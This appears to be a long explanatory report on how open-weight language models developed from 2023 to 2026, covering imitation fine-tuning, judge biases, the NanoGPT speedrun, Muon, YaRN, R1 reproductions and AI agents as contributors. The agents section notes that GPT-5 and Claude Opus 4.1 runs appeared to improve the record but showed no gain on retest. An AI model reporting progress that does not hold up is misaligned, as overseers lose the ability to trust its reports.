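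Most of the training data was a broad mixture of ChatGPT's answers, drawn from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers in a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. Gudibande and colleagues had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without telling them which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern. The researchers write that they were surprised by how good the models seemed.

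On three tests with known answers, however, the models trained on the broad mixture did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (writing short computer programs) and Natural Questions (factual questions). Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data didn't.

The team also made a second, narrow dataset by having ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. The scores on that test show how much depended on the match between the training data and the task:

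| Natural Questions score | Base model | After the broad mixture | After the narrow dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning on the broad mixture made both models worse. The narrow dataset was far smaller, but it closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues found that the broad models had learned ChatGPT's writing style, which helps explain why crowd workers liked them so much. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used one 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated 98% of the imitator's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. In one example, the imitator explained the difference between two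 reinforcement learning methods in a neat, confident list that was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling it from ChatGPT's answer, which was mostly right.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it already knows. Imitating ChatGPT broadly would take far more data, perhaps approaching the scale of pre-training, so the paper recommended that open developers work on stronger base models instead.

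This conclusion has some limits. The largest base model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the team used model size as a stand-in for quality. They tried only supervised fine-tuning on data that was easy to collect. They also could not see ChatGPT's training data, which may have included some of the test questions and inflated ChatGPT's scores.

Fine-tuning could evidently improve some test scores more than *The False Promise* suggests, at least for small models. In the Vicuna team's later tests, fine-tuning on 370 million tokens of ShareGPT conversations, more than twice the largest amount Gudibande and colleagues used, raised the smallest LLaMA's MMLU score from 35.2 to 47.1. At 65 billion parameters, fine-tuning helped little, if at all. The untouched LLaMA scored 63.4 on MMLU and Guanaco scored 62.2, while the best of the eight datasets that Dettmers and colleagues tried raised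 the score only to 63.9.

In June, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) published a wider comparison, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, which fine-tuned models of 6.7 to 65 billion parameters on 12 public datasets and tested them on knowledge, reasoning, programming and languages. No single dataset produced the best results on every test. Even the best model on each test reached, on average, only 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's. The best all-round model, Tülu 65B, averaged 56.7 across the tests, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT.

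Wang and colleagues also gave the clearest evidence that the base model matters. They trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of examples, so any difference came from pre-training:

| Base model | Tokens in pre-training | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

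Replacing LLaMA with LLaMA 2 added 7.4 points with the same fine-tuning data. The smallest LLaMA 2 scored slightly higher than the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA when both were fine-tuned on that data. Meta's new pre-training run therefore improved small open chatbots about as much as nearly doubling their size.

Wang and colleagues partly disagreed with Gudibande's group about imitation, which they thought could achieve a lot if the examples covered enough different skills. Some datasets produced large gains in particular skills. For example, training on worked solutions raised LLaMA-13B's score on a test of school mathematics from 14.5 to 40.0, though ChatGPT scored 76.0. The narrow dataset in *The False Promise* also worked because its examples covered the skill being tested, so the two groups' findings are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

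### GPT-4 as a judge

The Vicuna team soon tested its own scoring method for several possible flaws in GPT-4's verdicts (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). When GPT-4 compared pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and in another 30% it chose whichever answer came first. Order also affected Guanaco's headline result, 99.3% of ChatGPT's total score. Dettmers and colleagues averaged that figure from 101.9% when Guanaco's answer came first and 96.7% when it came second.

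Length could also mislead a judge. Zheng and colleagues padded some answers by repeating the items of a list in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version only 8.7% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude did so 91.3% of the time. But Wang and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem. Across their 13-billion-parameter models, how often GPT-4 picked a model's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different words and word-parts in them. Such answers may really be better, but a model that Wang's group trained only on ShareGPT won more often than Tülu 65B, despite being a fifth of the size and scoring much lower on the other tests.

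GPT-4 was also poor at marking mathematics. It accepted wrong answers to simple problems in 14 of 20 trials, including some problems it could solve when asked directly. The errors fell to three when it first worked out its own answer and was then shown that answer while marking. GPT-4 may also have favoured its own writing, since its win rate was about 10 percentage points higher when it was the judge than when people were, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure of the cause.

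Human judges had many of the same weaknesses as GPT-4. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. Crowd workers in Dettmers and colleagues' study ranked the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco above ChatGPT by a margin that implies it would win 63% of the time. Few people who used both for programming or mathematics would have ranked Guanaco higher. When the researchers themselves compared answers from ChatGPT and the largest Guanaco, they often disagreed about which was better.

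So replacing GPT-4 with people would not have solved the problem. Both were judging which answer they preferred, often on easy questions where a fluent reply was good enough. Zheng and colleagues' own results show how much the choice of test mattered. They wrote a harder set of 80 questions, MT-Bench, each with a follow-up:

| | LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, marked by GPT-4 out of 10 | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 8.99 |
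| MMLU, percentage correct | 47.0 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 86.4 |

Fine-tuning closed about 71% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 (the model behind the free version of ChatGPT) on MT-Bench, but only about 22% on MMLU. Even on MT-Bench, Vicuna scored 80% as high as GPT-3.5, not the 92% shown on the famous chart. It nearly matched GPT-3.5 in the humanities, where it won 47.5% of its comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 53.8% of its own, but in mathematics it won only 18.0% to GPT-3.5's 63.8%.

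In OpenAssistant's results, too, the claim of near parity with ChatGPT was roughly true for ordinary conversation but badly wrong for programming. One version, built on the 40-billion-parameter model Falcon, ranked above ChatGPT in comparisons of general answers but scored only 0.09 on HumanEval, a programming test on which ChatGPT scored 0.72. The LLaMA versions scored 0.20 at best.

### Better examples and more usable models

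Gudibande and colleagues had left open whether a much larger and richer set of examples could do what theirs did not. Microsoft researchers tried this in June 2023 with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA. They trained it on about five million answers from ChatGPT and then a million from GPT-4, with both models instructed to explain their reasoning step by step. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna-13B and about the same as ChatGPT, but well below GPT-4.

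Orca showed that imitation could transfer some reasoning ability, even to a fairly small base model. But Microsoft trained it on more than 100 times as many examples as Alpaca, so the result also supports the view that broad imitation takes a great deal of data. Developers later took the approach much further by training on the worked solutions of reasoning models.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Meta and several universities, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples. They took three-quarters of them from forums and how-to sites, picking varied questions with good answers, and wrote most of the rest themselves in a consistent style. When people compared models' answers to 300 prompts, they rated LIMA's as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a model of the same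 size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style to use with people. Gudibande and colleagues concluded something similar, but the hypothesis supports a more cheerful view of the 2023 projects. A small team with a strong base model can make it pleasant to use in a few weeks. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, filtering forum answers for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, without adding any examples.

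The evidence for LIMA was mostly about which answers people preferred, so it has the same weakness as the other chatbot comparisons. People judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, but when they had a preference, it was usually for GPT-4. When the team checked 50 of LIMA's answers individually, they judged that 44 met the request and 25 were excellent. These results are good evidence that people would find the model useful, but little evidence of its ability in difficult mathematics or programming.

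The base LLaMA model often repeated itself or wandered off the question, so it was of little use for practical tasks. After fine-tuning, it could draft a letter, hold a conversation or summarise a document on a user's own computer. Guanaco's smallest version needed only 5 gigabytes of memory, little enough for a modern phone. Researchers who had been able to study ChatGPT only through OpenAI's service now had a similar kind of model whose internals they could examine.

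Fine-tuning could also change how a model responded to offensive requests. Wang and colleagues found that, on a test designed to provoke toxic text, LLaMA-13B produced it in 82.6% of cases, while the version of Tülu built on LLaMA-13B did so in 0.1%. The fine-tuned models had learned to refuse from ChatGPT, along with the rest of its style, although the teams had not set out to make them safer. They seemed to refuse even more readily than ChatGPT did.

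The wave made a useful kind of chatbot much cheaper and more widely available. It narrowed the gap with the best closed models less than early scores suggested, and it did not advance the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 the day after Stanford released Alpaca, when open projects were still comparing their models with GPT-4's predecessors.

### How the memo's forecasts turned out

The Google researcher was right that fine-tuning would become cheap and routine. QLoRA quickly became a standard technique among developers working with LLaMA, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). Within weeks, LIMA and a study by Dettmers and colleagues also supported the memo's claim that data quality matters more than quantity. Dettmers and colleagues found that 9,000 examples from OpenAssistant made a better chatbot than 450,000 from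 an older collection of language tasks, but the older collection gave higher scores on MMLU, so the best data depended on the purpose.

Google and OpenAI eventually followed some of the memo's advice. Google began releasing small open-weight models, called Gemma, in 2024, and OpenAI resumed releasing weights in 2025. Both kept their strongest models closed.

The prediction that small models would win through faster iteration did not come true. Open-weight models did later match GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, but they did so because developers pre-trained better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended. The leading open-weight models also became very large. Kimi K2.5, for example, is 80 times the size of Vicuna. Fast iteration was still useful, but people repeatedly moved their data and methods to a new base model instead of improving the old one indefinitely.

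Meta did not keep the advantage that the memo's author saw in owning the model everyone built on. The fine-tuned models' datasets and training code were not tied to LLaMA, so developers had little reason to stay with it once a better base appeared. Cursor, for example, chose an open-weight model from Moonshot as the base for its coding model.

The memo's boldest forecast was that open alternatives would eventually eclipse Google and OpenAI unless the companies changed their stance. By late 2026 this had not happened, although both companies still kept their best models closed. Many customers also kept paying for closed models even though capable free ones were available. The memo's author had expected them to stop once free models were comparable in quality, but the best closed models stayed ahead for demanding work such as programming, and many customers were willing to pay for the difference.

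## What has open iteration contributed since 2023?

The 2023 chatbot projects shared data and code, but nearly all of them started from Meta's weights rather than from each other's. The NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest, comes closer to what the Google memo described, because each entrant starts from the record-holder's code and tries to improve it. It is also the best-documented case of open iteration, since every record comes with its code, a description and a measured time.

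### The NanoGPT speedrun

The contest grew out of code that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote to train a copy of GPT-2, a 2019 model. In May 2024, training the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Entrants use the same hardware and train on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until the model's loss on text it has not seen falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing between about 27 equally likely tokens.

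METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the first 77 records in April 2026. Between them, 36 contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold gain. A METR researcher used Claude Code to classify each record by where its main idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7-fold | Switching to the Flash Attention 3 library |
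| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0-fold | Skip connections borrowed from an image model, the U-Net |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | The Muon optimizer |

These gains multiply to about 31, allowing for rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress and invented ones for about 14%. These shares are rough because the boundaries between categories are matters of judgement.

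Many useful changes were also simple. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate produced about a 21-fold gain, and deeper ideas produced the remaining 1.5-fold or so. In record 12, for example, a contributor cut the time by 30% by moving the code to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently. The change was simple because someone else had already done the sophisticated work of writing the tool.

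Contributors relied less on imported techniques as they used up the obvious ones. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The improvements also became small. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists records from January 2025 onwards, and most of them cut the time by less than 2%. These gains still added up because each contributor kept the earlier improvements.

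This progress cost surprisingly little. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Cutting the record from 214 seconds to 86 takes about 91 such improvements, or around 1,500 hours and $230,000 at that rate. This excludes GPU time and the work of people who tried but never set a record, and METR regards its estimate as highly uncertain. Even so, the total is small compared with the millions of dollars developers spend on pre-training a single competitive model.

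### The annual rate of progress

The contest ran for about 22 months before METR's count, so the record improved by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{45}{1.43}\right)^{12/22} \approx 6.6$$

per year. That is far faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability. METR cites two analyses of GPT-2 training since 2019, by Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill, which both put the improvement in computing efficiency at only 1.6 or 1.7 times a year.

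The difference comes mostly from the starting date. At 1.6 times a year, seven years of progress come to about 27-fold, close to what the contestants achieved in 22 months. They could go that fast because they started from essentially a 2019 design and could use the many improvements published since. The first 20 records used techniques such as rotary position embeddings and normalised attention that were already standard in larger models. Gundlach spreads the gain over the years in which researchers made these discoveries, while the contest measures only the time contestants took to add them to this program.

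The contest's rate falls to about 1.3 times a year if only invented ideas count, and to about 2.4 if adapted ones count too. Both figures are much more plausible than 6.6 as estimates of how quickly open contributors extend what the field already knows, though neither is a clean measure of new discovery.

The catching up still had some value. Researchers have published many methods that seemed to work in their own experiments, and contestants tested them together on the same task, against a strong and improving baseline.

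### Muon

An optimizer is the part of the training software that calculates how to change each of a model's weights in response to its errors. For about a decade most developers used one called Adam, despite many attempts to replace it. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, the researcher Michael Crawshaw calls the failed alternatives a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, and several collaborators used it to introduce a new optimizer, Muon, in October 2024.

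Adam treats the weights as one long list of numbers and chooses the size of each weight's step separately. Muon works on a whole matrix at once. At each training step, the software computes the gradient, a matrix of the same shape that shows which changes would most quickly reduce the error, and keeps a running average of recent gradients, $M$. Any matrix can be written as

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top$$

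where $U$ and $V$ contain a set of independent directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of $M$ in each one, called its singular values. Usually a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update would mostly move the weights along those few. Muon discards the strengths and keeps the directions:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Every direction now gets the same size step, including weak ones that might otherwise take a long time to learn.

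Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates the result using only matrix multiplication. It scales $M$ down until no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result $X$, and then repeats this step five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b(XX^\top)X + c(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each repetition leaves the directions unchanged and turns every singular value $\sigma$ into $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$, where $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Singular values of 1 and 0.01, for example, both end up at about 0.70 after five repetitions. The results aren't all exactly 1, but training works despite this error.

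Contributors kept refining Muon. Mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute and New York University developed Polar Express, a method that uses the best constants for each repetition, and the contest adopted it. In Brunborg's list, the switch cut the time from 149 seconds to 148.6, or 0.3%, though the Simons Foundation, which runs the institute, features the method prominently in its account of the falling record.

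Muon was also used well beyond the contest. In February 2025, Moonshot researchers reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that it needed only about half as much computing as AdamW, the usual form of Adam, to reach the same loss. They had to make two changes to Muon first. Some weights grew too large in long training runs, so they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They also adjusted the size of the updates to suit matrices of different shapes.

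Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the contest's model, though it uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. At that size the scores inside the attention layers could grow out of control, so Moonshot added another correction that scales down the weights that produce them. It trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. Zhipu, another Chinese company, used Muon for GLM-4.5, released the same month. According to the Simons Foundation, DeepSeek released a model trained with Muon in 2026.

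An idea from a speedrun contest with a 124-million-parameter model was used in some of the strongest open-weight models within nine months. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had developed from Kimi K2, so the speedrun also contributed to a commercial coding product. This is good evidence that open iteration makes strong open-weight models cheaper to train, but weaker evidence about the frontier, where the leading models were closed and their developers did not say which optimizers they used.

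### Longer contexts

In 2023, hobbyists had already developed methods that let large models handle longer texts. LLaMA's context length, the amount of text it could process at once, was only 2,048 tokens, and training a new model on longer texts would have been expensive.

LLaMA records each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside the model. It rotates pair $i$ of the token at position $m$ by an angle of $m\theta_i$, where the speed $\theta_i$ differs from pair to pair. The fast pairs help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart, and the slow pairs help it distinguish positions that are far apart. Past position 2,048, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output quickly becomes nonsense.

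In June 2023 a developer known as kaiokendev posted a simple remedy, dividing every position by a constant. Dividing by four squeezes 8,192 positions into the range the model was trained on. Meta researchers independently published the same idea within days. But squeezing the positions slows the fast pairs, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish. Another developer, bloc97, soon suggested on Reddit's forum for local language models keeping the fast pairs almost unchanged and slowing only the slowest pairs by the full factor. Others on the forum tried variations.

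Bloc97, whose real name is Bowen Peng, then worked with Jeffrey Quesnelle and two other researchers on a more careful version. In *YaRN* (2023), they kept the original speed for pairs that turn more than 32 times within the old context length, applied the full slowdown to pairs that turn less than once, and used a mixture for pairs in between. They also slightly adjusted how sharply the model concentrates its attention. The model still needs some fine-tuning on long texts, but they reported that this took a tenth as many tokens as earlier methods did.

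DeepSeek used YaRN to extend V3's context window from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000, with 1,000 training steps at each stage. This took 119,000 GPU hours, roughly 4% of the computing for the whole model, or about $238,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. In 2025, a speedrun contributor adopted YaRN and cut the record time by 2.2%.

Methods from forum posts became part of a leading open-weight model in about 18 months. They helped open developers catch up and let people with one GPU use longer documents. They did not extend the frontier in this case, since Anthropic already offered a closed model with a 100,000-token context in May 2023.

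### Why small-scale gains may not transfer

People remember successes like Muon and YaRN, but most speedrun records have not had similar success. Some could not, because they exploit details of the contest. In one record, a contributor saved 0.6% by tightening a software limit to match the number of documents that FineWeb typically packs into a batch. In another, someone stopped the model from predicting impossible continuations during the final test. These changes make the program faster or lower its loss on this task without improving the training of other models.

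Other techniques behave differently in longer training. Weight decay was harmful in the speedrun for a long time, because the model trains for only a minute or two and its weights don't have time to grow too large. But Moonshot found it essential for Muon at large scale, so a developer who relied on the speedrun results would have left out a technique they needed.

The contest can also miss improvements that help only large models, since an idea that slows a tiny model would not set a record even if it greatly helped a large one. METR cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest historical gains in efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

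Even Muon's advantage may shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford compared optimizers after tuning AdamW as carefully as its rivals. The best matrix-based optimizers, a group that includes Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for a model with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. This conflicts with Moonshot's twofold estimate, which came from its own comparison with larger models, so the benefit at a trillion parameters is uncertain. Muon probably helped Moonshot and Zhipu, since they kept using it, but their continued use doesn't show how much it saved.

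The latest records are even harder to interpret. By October 2026 contributors had reduced the time to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg then reported a run of 6.7 seconds. In that run, the CPUs build a table from 37 billion tokens of text while the GPUs train the model. The table lists which tokens follow each short sequence, and the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only a few times in the larger collection. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's has a loss below 0.2. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from common short phrases.

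Cutting the time from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds is a 400-fold improvement, but it is unlikely to make training a frontier model 400 times cheaper. Much of the prediction comes from the table, so the network can learn less and still reach the target. A large model that has already memorised most common phrases would probably gain much less from the table's hints.

### Reproducing R1's training method

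The speedrun also measures only pre-training, which is just part of what makes models better. According to figures OpenAI published in late 2026, its models' pre-training loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The commentary in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models, though a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

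When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, open developers got their first detailed look at how to train a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek described its method and published the weights, but withheld the training data and code. Within weeks, several groups had reproduced parts of the method on much smaller models.

The simplest reproduction of DeepSeek's basic method was TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley. They trained base models from Alibaba's Qwen series to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The software rewarded correct answers and gave no worked examples. For less than $30 of computing, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to try combinations, check them and go back when they failed, while one with half a billion only guessed. TinyZero confirmed that the method worked elsewhere, but only on a very narrow task.

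Others aimed at AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American school mathematics contest:

| Project | Starting model and method | Cost of training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions | About 7 H100 hours, or $14 at $2 an hour | 26.7% before, 56.7% after |
| DeepScaleR | A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems | 3,800 A100 hours, or about $4,500 | 28.8% before, 43.1% after |
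| Open-R1 | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 350,000 of R1's solutions | Not published | 52.7%, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent |

For s1, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected a Google reasoning model's solutions to 59,000 questions, then chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and well presented. They also made their own model think for longer by replacing its stop signal with the word "Wait", which often led it to correct a mistake. This raised the score from 50% to 56.7%. The $14 excludes the cost of collecting solutions and testing different selections.

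DeepScaleR saved computing during training by limiting its model to short answers at first and raising the limit in stages. The small model slightly outscored OpenAI's o1-preview, a much larger closed model from September 2024, on one test. Hugging Face, the hosting company, organised Open-R1 to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had withheld. Open-R1 mainly produced public datasets and code that other developers could use with any base model.

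These projects made reasoning models much easier to study and train, but their scores no longer looked like rapid progress in capability after other researchers checked them.

### Noise, weak baselines and spurious rewards

On a test of 30 questions, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. If a model had a 40% chance of answering each question correctly and tried each one once, its score would have a standard error of about 9 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of the new models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Changing only the random seed, which determines how the model samples its answers, often moved scores by 5 to 15 points. The wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer and even the hardware also affected scores.

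Some teams had tested their own model under better conditions than the baseline model they started from. If the baseline reaches its output limit before it finishes, or writes a correct answer in a format that the marking program doesn't recognise, training can appear to improve its mathematics when it has mostly fixed its formatting. When Hochlehnert and colleagues removed these differences, they found that reinforcement learning on small distilled models usually brought little improvement, and that some of the gains disappeared on newer problems. DeepScaleR was an exception. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, as in s1 and Open-R1, produced more reliable gains.

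*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning raised a model's mathematics score even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its score rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched deliberately wrong ones, and 21.4 points when they assigned rewards at random.

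Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing out its reasoning as Python code, without running it. It did this in about 65% of its answers before the training, and those answers were more often right. The training algorithm limits how far each update can move the model, and this limit tends to favour whatever the model already does most. Training with random rewards therefore made it write code in more than 90% of answers, and its accuracy rose. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the useful habit.

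Reinforcement learning may still teach models something, since true rewards did best and also worked on other model families. But a large share of the gains in early 2025 probably came from drawing out abilities that Alibaba's pre-training had already put into Qwen, or from test questions in its training data. Because the field had come to depend heavily on this one family of base models, many independent groups could make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other's results.

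Open release also let others find the mistake within months. Hochlehnert and colleagues could retest the models because anyone could download them, and Shao's group could try the same training on several base models. Some of the work that followed R1 improved the training method. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's algorithm penalised each token of a wrong answer less when the answer was longer, which encouraged long wrong answers, and they published a correction. Fixes like this can help a developer with far more computing power, as Cursor found when it adopted a published correction for Composer 2.

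### AI agents as contributors

If AI agents can do this kind of work, open iteration may no longer depend on how many people take part. The speedrun is a useful test of whether they can, since agents can start from the same code as human contributors and get a precise score. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave agents 19 tasks, each of which provided the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next. They struggled even with detailed hints about the change they had to make.

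By March 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a human. Each cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%, and together they cut it by about 4%, during a period in which the record fell by about 44%. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, though the ideas behind many human records were no deeper. One agent, Station, also noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody published how many attempts the agents made or how much direction they received, so it is hard to judge how cost-effective they were.

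METR therefore ran six agents itself, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds and counting the cost of both GPUs and models. To compare the agents with people, it estimated the budget at which a human would achieve the same improvement, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The results ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, of which a maintainer would accept about 70%.

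Agents did well on small budgets but then ran out of ideas. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within reach, but more money doesn't help it reach higher branches, while a human can keep picking at roughly the same cost per apple.

Agents were more successful in another part of the speedrun, where entrants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which made about 10,000 training runs using 14,000 GPU hours. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps and the GPT-5.5 agent in 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

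Both agents depended heavily on human work. When the company required each idea to be new, neither could improve on the baseline. Later the human record overtook theirs, and they regained the lead by building on methods that people had just published. Claude had stopped to wait for instructions, and it found the most important of these methods only because Prime Intellect's staff restarted it and it then checked for new submissions. The staff intervened about 100 times, often just to ask what an agent was doing. The agents were good at combining methods and adjusting settings, but they tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped.

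Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a harder test from August 2026. The company gave 18 models the same task without internet access, in 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. The models started from 3,290 steps and had information that a better method existed. Humans had by then submitted an entry with a claimed result of 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human entry. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Kimi K3 52%, while most of the others closed less than 30%.

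This was a big advance on the spring, when agents had needed recent human submissions. The models had still learned from published research during training, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Most of the models had similar ideas. The better ones tested those ideas more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and returning to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Weaker models often abandoned a good idea after one failed experiment, even though the failure was sometimes caused by their own coding error.

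Small differences in the ranking mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day. But the best model's lead is much larger than that. If models keep improving at this rate, the number of people willing to spend evenings on a contest will matter less, and the amount of computing available will matter more. That would favour companies with many GPUs, whether or not they publish their results. Experiments already accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs.

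### What closed laboratories adopt

Closed developers know about this work. Keller Jordan now works at OpenAI, and OpenAI uses a version of the speedrun to test its own models' research ability. Noah Amsel, a mathematician who helped develop Polar Express, told the Simons Foundation that some frontier-scale models use it, but the foundation's article does not name the models.

Outsiders can't tell how much these companies gain from open iteration. It advanced the frontier if they adopted Muon, as Moonshot did, but it only helped open developers catch up if the companies already had something as good and kept it secret. The same doubt applies to YaRN and the corrections to R1's training method.

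Closed companies have good reasons not to disclose which methods they use. When OpenAI released its pre-training figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. A list of the methods behind those figures would help competitors much more. Because open developers publish what they adopt and closed ones mostly don't, the public record provides much clearer evidence that open iteration helps open-weight models than it could provide of any effect on the frontier.

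## How far behind the best closed models are open ones?

Researchers usually measure how far open models are behind closed ones by the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Most measurements from 2026 put the lag at three to seven months. It appears to be longer on tests whose questions are secret, and for models small enough to run on a home computer.

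### How researchers measure the lag

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date $t$, and the model scores $S$ on some test. If the first closed model to score at least $S$ came out on date $T$, the open model's lag is $t - T$.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Nobody had released a better open model by 3 December, so open models were then 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open model, so the average lag over all days is higher than the average over release days.

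We can measure the lag only at levels that open models have already reached. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody will know how long open models take to close that gap until one matches Claude's score.

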